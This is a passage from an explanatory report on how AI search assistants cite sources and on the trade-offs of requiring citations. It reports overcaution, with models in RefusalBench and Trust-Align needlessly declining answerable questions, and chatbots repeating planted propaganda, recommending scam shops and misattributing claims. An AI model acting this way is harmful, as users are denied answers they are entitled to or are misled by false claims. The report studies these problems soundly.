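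Measuring the effect of citing requires answering each question with and without citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval, which would at least separate the effect of the retrieved pages from that of its training. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, made a similar comparison with four other models. They took 1,000 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and let each model decide when to search. They then turned search off, repeated the questions for which each model had searched, and had a judge model score factual accuracy out of 5.

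| Model | Questions | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Search helped three of the models and slightly hurt Claude, which used search on the most questions. These results show the effect of searching, not of citing. They also depend on a judge whose scores came within one point of the typical human score for only 67% of 30 sampled answers.

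### Comparing claims instead of whole answers

Amani and colleagues also compared individual claims, which avoids some of the problems of comparing whole answers. They collected chat histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, selected the answers that drew on web searches, and split them into claims. They looked for support for each claim first in the citations attached to it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the assistant had found but not cited. A small judge model with web search scored each claim for truth out of 5.

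| Where the claim had support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own citations | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Other citations in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Pages found but not cited | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| None of these | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

The conversations differed between products, so only comparisons within a column are very informative. In every column, claims without support scored lowest, though the Claude figures are too uncertain to add much evidence. These results are better evidence than the health audit that supported claims are more often true, because they compare individual claims and aren't lowered by what an answer leaves out.

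The citation itself seems to matter less, since claims that matched a page the assistant had found but not cited scored nearly as well as claims with citations. In these conversations, a claim's score depended mainly on whether the search had found a page that agreed with it. The pattern was less clear when the researchers asked the models their 1,000 questions directly. For GPT-5.3, claims scored 3.47 with support from their own citations, 2.88 with support only from uncited pages, and 2.60 with none.

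The scoring may exaggerate the connection between support and truth. The judge looked for evidence on the web, as the assistants had, so both scores would tend to be higher for claims that appear on many pages than for true claims that few pages mention. People also found factual accuracy hard to score on this scale. When three annotators rated 30 whole answers, they agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

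### Why the unsupported rates differ so much

The remaining audit measured support but not truth. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into single factual claims and had Grok 4.1 Fast compare 98,020 of these claims with the cited pages. Grok classified 11.0% as unsupported: 7.0% did not appear in the retrieved text, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with each other. In one contradiction, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while the cited text described a flyby.

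The researchers conclude that source quality and support are largely independent, which would mean that better sources alone won't fix unsupported claims. But they don't report a correlation between source quality and support. The correlation they do report (r ≈ 0.31, p = 0.19) is between support and how often overviews appear for each topic.

Their averages by topic suggest a mild connection between support rates and the credibility of the cited sites, which averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five topics with the highest support rates, including health, politics and science, had slightly above-average credibility (0.74 to 0.77). Technology, shopping, and jobs and education had some of the lowest support rates and below-average credibility (0.62 to 0.69). But these are only eight of 19 topics, and some of the low support rates reflect live information, such as school closures, that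 changed before the researchers fetched the pages. The averages also can't show whether, within a topic, overviews with better sources report them more accurately.

The three audits put the share of unsupported claims at 11%, 33% and about 43%. They used different methods, as the table shows.

| | Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Hard factual questions | Detailed health questions |
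| What counts as one claim | A single fact | A sentence or claim | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Text checked | All cited pages, in full | Linked passages only | Pages cited for that statement, in full |
| Judge model | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Unreadable pages | Ignored, so a claim could fail for lack of them | Overview left out | Statement set aside unless another cited page supported it |
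| Unsupported | 11% | 33% | 43% (53% before correction) |

Trending searches are probably the easiest to support, because many pages repeat the date of a sports event or the winner of an Oscar. Splitting answers into single facts adds easy claims. One overview about the 2026 NFL Draft yielded 13 claims, including that the draft lasts three days. But difficulty explains only part of the gap. In the health audit, the unsupported rate before correction was 48% for the simplest questions and 54% for the most complex. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found only 5% of health claims unsupported, though their sample had just 74 health overviews.

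The choice of which text to check a claim against probably matters more. Oumi would fail a claim if its support was elsewhere on the cited page, and Agnoli and colleagues would fail one if its support was on a page cited for a different statement. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery would pass both claims. The strict approach suits a reader who wants to click on one citation and find the claim there, while the lenient one is better for finding claims that no cited page supports.

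Unreadable pages raise the lowest figure. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery didn't retrieve pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so claims that depended on those pages counted as unsupported. If those pages supported every unsupported claim that could have come from them, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The other two audits avoided this problem by leaving out the affected material, but their results therefore cover only overviews or statements whose pages could be read.

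The results also depend heavily on who or what judges the statements. On the same 100 statements, people marked 33% as unsupported and HallOumi marked 46%. Grok agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 verdicts and was too lenient on the other two. Google may also have changed the overviews between the first audit in February and the last in September. The differences between 11%, 33% and 43% are therefore weak evidence about which kinds of questions get the best-supported answers.

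## False claims taken faithfully from unreliable sources

The support checks in all three audits of AI Overviews would pass a false claim copied accurately from an unreliable page, such as the fan page that gives the wrong birth year for George Harrison. Such an error arises in three stages: a search returns a page with a false claim, the model picks that page from the results, and the model repeats the claim even if other pages disagree. Most studies look at only one of these stages, and many rate the websites without checking the claims.

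### What the search returns

In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The shelling was real, so accurate reports were available too. Accurate reports are harder to find when an event is wholly invented, because the people who made it up write about it first and reliable outlets have little reason to mention it until a fact-checker does. Before then, a search may find only false pages, and a model that has to cite something will have nothing better to cite. Researchers call this lack of reliable pages a data void.

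A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

Reliable pages may also be inaccessible to the model. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) notes that chatbots can usually draw only on freely available scientific articles, which are 30–50% of those published. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, models answered questions about China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, which could affect both a model's training text and its search results.

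### Which sources the model cites

Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite better or worse sources than ordinary Google results. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) collected 2.8 million AI and ordinary search results and found that the overviews linked to fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible, averaging 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the other links on the first page. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews' sources scored slightly lower than ordinary results on four of six criteria and about the same on the other two.

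| | Aral and colleagues | Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Real searches from existing collections | Trending US searches | Detailed health questions |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| What they rated | Whole websites | Mostly whole websites | Individual pages |
| Rating | Credibility categories from one ratings site | One score combining several expert and crowd ratings | Six yes-or-no criteria, such as a visible date |
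| Compared with | Ordinary results | All links on the first page | Top five results |
| Overview sources | Less credible | More credible | Slightly lower |

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. The first pages that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected had about 32 links each. Half of these led to social media and video platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with only 14% of the overviews' citations. Facebook scores 0.407 on their scale, so these links lower the first page's average. But few people read 32 links, and the overviews' advantage disappears when the comparison covers only the top of the page.

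| Ordinary results included | Credibility of overview sources | Credibility of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The overview scores vary because each row leaves out searches without a rated site on both sides.)

The overviews' sources and the first five search results were almost equally credible. Agnoli and colleagues also used the first five results and found small differences, with a largest effect size of 0.19. The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. In the health audit, however, the overviews cited more commercial sites such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more academic health systems and government services.

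The finding by Aral and colleagues depends heavily on Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that grades news outlets. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) explains how MBFC calculates its credibility rating. An outlet can earn up to 4 points for its factual record, 3 for political neutrality, 2 for traffic, and 1 for being at least ten years old. It loses 1 or 2 points if its country has little press freedom. A total of 6 or more means high credibility, and 3 to 5 means medium.

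Two young American sites with the same good factual record (3 points) and medium traffic (1 point) can get different credibility ratings from MBFC. If the first is rated least biased, it gets 3 more points, for a total of 7 (high credibility), while if the second leans clearly left or right, it gets only 1 more, for a total of 5 (medium credibility). Aral and colleagues merged the medium category into the low one, so they would count the second site as low-credibility even though it is just as accurate. MBFC had also rated only about a fifth of the domains in their results. Their finding shows that overviews cited fewer of the sites MBFC ranks highest, but not that the cited sites were less accurate.

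This doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery switched to MBFC's separate rating for factual reporting, the overviews still did better than the whole first page, but they found no significant difference with a measure based on how news sites link to one another. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) also used MBFC's factual ratings and ranked Bing ahead of the other search engines it tested, including AI ones. The questions in these studies differ too, and Google changed its system between them.

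None of these ratings measures truth, support or even source reliability, since a newspaper with an excellent record can print a wrong date and a partisan site can report an election result correctly. In the health audit, the ratings of the cited pages barely correlated with physicians' scores for the overviews (−.05 for one set of criteria and .10 for the other).

A study of ChatGPT shows that it is hard to judge pages by their visible features. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in January 2026, asked for sources with links, and examined the 615 sources it gave. About 76% came from institutions they called established, including hospitals, government agencies, journals and Wikipedia. Wikipedia was cited most, at 10.7% of the total, followed by the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic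 at nearly 10% each.

Yet 60.8% of the sources listed no references, and 64.7% named no author. These omissions are weak evidence that a page is unreliable, because hospitals' pages for patients often leave out both. Only 13% of the pages from medical institutions, such as the Mayo Clinic, listed references, compared with all of the pages from encyclopedias such as Wikipedia. The researchers also found that 40.7% of the sources had no visible date or dated from before 2020, but they put both kinds in one category, so it is unclear how many were old. They did not check whether the pages were correct or compare them with ordinary search results.

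### How models weigh pages that disagree

Early evidence suggested that language models were poor at discounting bad pages returned by a search. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models conflicting pages and recorded which answer the models chose. The models tended to follow whichever page was more relevant to the wording of the question, and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

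*SealQA* (Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested a later generation of models on factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results, and scored the answers for truth. On the hardest set, OpenAI's o3 answered 17.1% correctly and o4-mini 6.3%, even with search tools, and more reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers had picked those questions because models kept failing them, so low scores were to be expected. Newer models soon did much better. In November 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported about 56% for its Kimi K2 Thinking model.

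A claim's source does affect how models treat it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information attributed to different sources. The models favored claims attributed to government bodies and newspapers over those attributed to individuals and social media accounts. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. People may also start to believe a rumor after reading it on several websites, although the repetition adds little evidence that it is true.

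Some of the chatbots NPR tested did examine where a claim came from. When asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

Preferring respectable publishers can also backfire, because propagandists impersonate them. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Lawfare reports that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, so a model that trusts well-known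 publishers also has to check that the material really came from them.

### Planted falsehoods

The best-known tests of deliberate contamination come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard asks popular chatbots about false claims already circulating online and counts how often the chatbots repeat them. The results measure whether answers are true, not whether sources support them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*.

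| Response | August 2024 (%) | August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| No answer | 31 | 0 |
| Other | 51 | 65 |

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to decline. Declining less often explains only part of the rise. In 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18 of every 69 answers they gave, or 26%. If they had kept that error rate in 2025 while answering every prompt, the 2025 figure would have been 26%. So about 8 points of the 17-point rise come from answering more often, and the other 9 from a higher error rate. The prompts that chatbots used to decline may have been harder than the rest, in which case answering them would account for more of the rise.

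The share of responses that avoided repeating the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. So someone who asked about a rumor in 2025 was more likely than a year earlier to get a false answer, but also more likely to get an acceptable one. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly reported that answering more prompts and searching the web had made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread misinformation on others.

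The Decoder reports that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of responses, Gemini in about 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in nearly 47%. Perplexity had repeated none in 2024, according to Euronews (2025). Each chatbot got only 30 prompts, covering ten false claims in three wordings each, so Claude and Gemini differ by two responses. One of the three wordings was written as if by someone who wanted to spread the claim, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

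Perplexity did far better in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), which rated the sites that assistants cited on topics prone to misinformation. Only 0.7% of its citations went to non-credible sites, the lowest rate in the test. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. Both results for Perplexity can be right, since NewsGuard counted false answers while this study rated websites. NewsGuard also chose recent claims that were spreading online, for which reliable pages may have been scarce.

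### How common the contamination is

NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots on false narratives from a Russian-linked network of 167 websites that posed as local newspapers. It reported in June 2024 that the chatbots repeated the narratives in a third of their responses. In March 2025, it found almost the same rate for the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The Pravda network has few human readers, and NewsGuard suggested that it was aimed at AI systems.

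Alyukov and colleagues tested that theory on four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, much less than NewsGuard found, and 8% referred to Pravda websites. These references appeared mainly when few reliable pages covered the subject, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information more than successful manipulation. The two studies used different chatbots and questions, so neither rate refutes the other.

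A joint test by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026 was also fairly reassuring. The researchers asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. A debunking had to challenge the claim at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The test did not include requests from people trying to spread the claims, so its results can't show whether chatbots had improved since NewsGuard's 2025 audit.

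NPR also put the questions to four search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often than the ordinary search results. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard favored the search engines, because a page with one good link passed even if a reader would have clicked on another. However, one of the four was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate for search. The AI summaries above the results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed on most of those for which they appeared.

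AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage over search probably came from how they weighed the pages rather than from finding more reliable ones. Bad sources may still have contributed to some failures, since Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links.

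Other people plant false claims for money or to prove a point. A BBC journalist planted a made-up claim that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, and ChatGPT repeated it to other users. Few other pages would have discussed his hot-dog eating, so a search was unlikely to find one that contradicted him.

The same gap can cost shoppers money. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, including knockoff sellers and imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. The chatbots did worst on small brands and questions about regional websites,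 probably because fewer genuine pages compete with the fakes. A fake shop also passes a check that the cited page supports the answer, since its pages do offer the brand for sale.

### Whether a published correction changes the answer

If missing information is the problem, publishing it should help. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in a trial it reported in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article and again once it was online.

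In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. The published list includes 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before the article appeared and six errors afterwards. Some corrections clearly reached the models. Grok and one Gemini model had made false statements about an AI-generated image of burning ambulances and a supposed confrontation in Parliament, but later gave correct answers that cited Full Fact's articles. All the models that had treated a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window as real also gave correct answers later.

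Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real image from the Artemis II mission, although Grok and another Gemini model had corrected themselves using the fact check. Grok dropped a quotation that it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Of the six later errors, five repeated an earlier mistake and one was new. Full Fact doesn't report how many models answered correctly on each of the other 28 claims when asked again, so it's unclear whether corrections fixed them. It also had no comparison group of false claims without a published correction. Some answers might have changed anyway, because other outlets covered the story or because models can answer the same question differently on different days. The best evidence that publishing the fact checks helped is that some answers cited them.

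The trial is also only partly about unreliable sources. Most of the 33 claims concern pictures and videos that the models failed to identify, and a model can fail at that without reading a false web page. One of the clearest cases of a bad source came up by accident. A Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

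OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact used the companies' developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps, and gave the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran that test after the fact checks had appeared, so it can't show what the website would have answered before then.

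Corrections can also work more slowly, through training. Wack told NPR that training on fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers to these questions. A model could then answer correctly from memory even if its search returned only false pages.

### Allowing only approved sources

A developer can avoid many planted pages, such as those from scam shops and fake newspapers, by letting the model retrieve documents only from an approved list. Some specialist tools, including the legal research products, already work this way.

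Some evidence suggests that curated material helps. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models judged the truth of political claims. Answering from memory, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning added little and built-in web search was not enough, but high-quality curated evidence improved the results. That evidence came from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, whose verdicts also served as the correct answers. The test therefore shows how models can perform when the curated evidence already contains the answer.

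Many questions have no answer in any approved collection. A list of major English-language outlets would exclude the best evidence on some subjects. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that in one of his tests, the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and used it. Local newspapers, small specialist sites and new publications are also easy to leave out because nobody has rated them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked the overviews' citations against ratings for 11,520 domains and found no score for about 40% of them. Many of these unrated citations went to social media platforms or to organizations' own websites, such as nfl.com, which is a good source for a football schedule.

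Someone also has to decide which sources to include on the list, and ratings that look neutral can contain political judgments. Under MBFC's formula, an outlet with a good factual record (3 points), a slight political leaning (2) and medium traffic (1) gets 6 points, which counts as high credibility. The same outlet in a country that MBFC classes as totally oppressed loses 2 points and drops to medium credibility. A developer who approved only high-credibility sites would then exclude independent journalists in countries where state media dominate. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also object that the ratings are one person's opinions, although researchers often treat them as authoritative. A developer could reduce this problem by approving sources separately for each subject, but that takes far more work.

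Even a well-chosen source goes out of date. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive political questions, but they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

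An approved list of sources doesn't prevent these errors, as the old dosing guideline left in a hospital's collection shows. The developer has to remove or replace outdated pages when the rules change, and record when and where each page applies. That is feasible for a hospital with a few hundred guidelines, but much harder for an assistant that answers questions about everything.

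## What is left out or refused when every claim needs a source

A model limited to an approved list of sources will find nothing to cite for some questions. A model that can search the whole web has this problem less often, but it still has it, because many true claims aren't on any page it can read. If a model must cite a source for everything, it has to leave those claims out or decline the question.

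### True claims that no page contains

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get home by train after a concert, and the assistant finds three pages.

| Page | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The venue's listing | The concert ends at 22:45 |
| A visitor guide | The walk from the venue to the station takes 35 minutes |
| The railway timetable | The last train leaves at 23:10 |

The useful answer is a warning that anyone who stays to the end will miss the last train by ten minutes, but none of the pages contains it. If the system keeps only sentences that a single page supports, it will delete the warning and keep the three facts. The remaining answer is true and has perfect citation recall and precision, but the reader may still miss the train.

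A looser rule, like the one Liu and colleagues used, would keep the warning, because the three pages together support it. Other claims are hard to support even with several pages. One example from Menick and colleagues is the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. To support it with quotations, a model would have to go through every president's occupations. They also mention statistical claims, such as the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", which someone would have to establish by counting.

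Common knowledge is a different problem, because sources exist but nobody may want them cited. Developers of early systems disagreed about whether it needs a citation. One rule required a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", while the measure used for LaMDA, a Google chatbot, excluded widely recognized truths, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023).

Models mostly lack unwritten expertise, but a user can supply it. A nurse might tell an assistant how her ward handles a bed shortage and ask for a handover note. The note needs to include that practice even though it isn't written down anywhere.

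Sources on very recent events may not exist yet. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *DeclineCraft* with additions to the video game Minecraft. They gave models documents from before April 2025 and asked, for example, how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki didn't cover the item until July 2025. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the documents did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognized in the game and would provide 0 points. A missing page is not evidence that an item doesn't exist, and a rule that made Qwen3 32B decline would have prevented this false answer.

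Sometimes a source exists but the model can't find or open it. Most scientific articles are behind paywalls, and an assistant that searches only in English may find nothing about a town that local newspapers cover every day. A strict citation rule therefore removes more from answers about places and subjects with little free material in major languages. The experiments below don't show how much each kind of omission contributes to the total.

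### What GopherCite gained by declining

Menick and colleagues were the first to measure clearly how much a citing system gains from being able to decline to answer. Their system, GopherCite, used a language model with 280 billion parameters. It sent each question to Google, read the top results and wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each with one exact quotation. A second model, trained on about 33,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers, scored the candidates, and the system showed the highest-scoring one.

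Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported it. They were also told to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so the support ratings partly reflect truth. GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported on 80% of 115 factual questions from Google searches and 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Reference answers from human annotators met both criteria on 83.5% of the factual questions.

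The researchers then had the system reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The table converts these results to counts per 100 questions, using exactly 90% and 80%.

| Questions | Plausible and supported | Other answers | Declined |
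|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Factual, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On the factual questions, declining to answer removed 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. It worked better on the explanatory questions, where it removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. More good answers would probably be lost on ordinary questions, because Menick and colleagues chose questions that suited the system. The factual questions all had a known short answer in Wikipedia, and the explanatory questions all had a popular Reddit answer that linked to a source.

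### Why declining leaves supported falsehoods in place

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, most of GopherCite's answers were rated plausible and supported by their quotes, but only 22.4% were truthful. The original Gopher model, which cited nothing, was truthful 31.0% of the time. However, the test counts noncommittal replies as truthful, and Gopher gave more of them, so the gap doesn't show that quoting made the model more likely to repeat misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was similar, at 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite.

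GopherCite once answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, quoting a page about *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do this. It did better when a published source corrected the misconception. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%.

The threshold for declining would probably not have blocked the answer about firemen. The scoring model was trained on which answers raters preferred and accepted as supported, so a false answer with a convincing quotation could score well. The system would also decline to give a true answer if there was nothing to quote for it, because that answer would score badly.

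At most 38% of GopherCite's supported answers on TruthfulQA were true, so even if a perfect filter had removed every unsupported answer, at least three in five of the remaining answers would have been false.

### Whether better citations make answers less useful

Liu and colleagues found in early 2023 that search assistants with more precise citations seemed less useful to readers. They sent 1,450 questions to four products. Annotators checked the citations and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative.

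| Product | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 58.7 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7 | 68.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 67.6 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 11.1 | 4.62 |

The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, but it is based on only four products, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. In the same data, the correlation between citation recall and usefulness was only about −0.5. NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the questions, while the others answered nearly all of them, and its citations were no more precise than Perplexity's.

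The researchers' explanation is more convincing than the correlation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations precise even when the text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. No single page was likely to answer that question, which was an essay question from an Oxford entrance exam. Across the four products, citations fully supported only 44.3% of the sentences in answers to these exam questions, compared with 51.5% of sentences overall.

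Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, ran a better-controlled test. For each question, they gave GPT-4 a set of source passages and had it write an answer made mostly of quotations. They then had it rewrite that answer in three ways:

- a paraphrase that contained the same information as the quotations
- a shorter version that could drop details and combine steps of reasoning, but not add claims
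- a free version that could add information from the model's memory

One study compared language model answers with plain excerpts from the sources, using some questions that required combining facts from several sources. As the answers moved further from the sources' wording, people rated them up to 200% more useful. But the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and readers took up to three times as long to check the citations.

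Because the versions drew on the same material, this is much stronger evidence of a trade-off than a comparison of four products. It doesn't show which version was most often true, since the ratings measured usefulness and support. The trade-off may be smaller for current models, which combine sources more accurately, but neither study tested them.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

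The timing of citations could also affect what an answer leaves out. Saxena and Gaur found a trade-off between precision and coverage, most clearly on FEVER, a collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia. The table also includes ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, and shows that the choice of method matters at least as much as the timing.

| Dataset | Method | Citation correctness (%) | Coverage (%) |
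|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | While writing, with step-by-step reasoning | 94 | 27 |
| FEVER | While writing, with ordinary retrieval | 77 | 70 |
| FEVER | Afterwards, with repeated searches | 77 | 74 |
| ALCE | While writing, with step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 37 |
| ALCE | While writing, with ordinary retrieval | 32 | 34 |
| ALCE | Afterwards, with repeated searches | 42 | 75 |

On FEVER, the large trade-off appeared only with step-by-step reasoning, and ordinary retrieval while writing did about as well as citing afterwards. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures.

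The correctness column combines citation precision and recall, and the coverage column gives the share of the citations on a reference list that appear in the answer, so neither measures truth. An answer could have high coverage and still omit the conclusion the reader needed. The 27% coverage figure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers define citation recall almost the same way but report 88% for the same method. Nearly all the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

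### Training models to decline

Telling a model to answer only from the documents can make it decline too often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages so that some questions no longer had a reliable answer, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. With one passage per question, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of those it could have answered. Those answerable questions had minor flaws that a careful reader could resolve, so the rate would probably be lower on questions without them.

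Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest at declining to answer when given one passage, at 73.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest when given several documents, at 47.4%. To get credit, models also had to give the right reason for declining, so these scores understate how often they recognized that something was wrong.

Weak documents can make models answer more readily. But *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that unhelpful documents may also lead a model to decline questions whose answers it knows.

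Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, tried to train models to answer when the documents they were given were sufficient and decline when they were not. Their method, Trust-Align, used about 19,000 examples, each with a question, some documents, a good response and a bad one. When the documents were insufficient, the good response declined and the bad one answered. In other examples, the bad response declined an answerable question, left out facts in the documents, or attached poor or redundant citations. Training made the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

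The table compares Trust-Align with FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite, using results for Llama 3.2 3B on a set of ambiguous factual questions. The counts are converted from the published percentages. A question counted as answerable if the documents contained at least one of the reference answers.

| What the model did | FRONT | Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted an answerable question (out of 610) | 602 | 543 |
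| Needlessly declined an answerable question | 8 | 67 |
| Attempted an unanswerable question (out of 338) | 301 | 195 |
| Correctly declined an unanswerable question | 37 | 143 |

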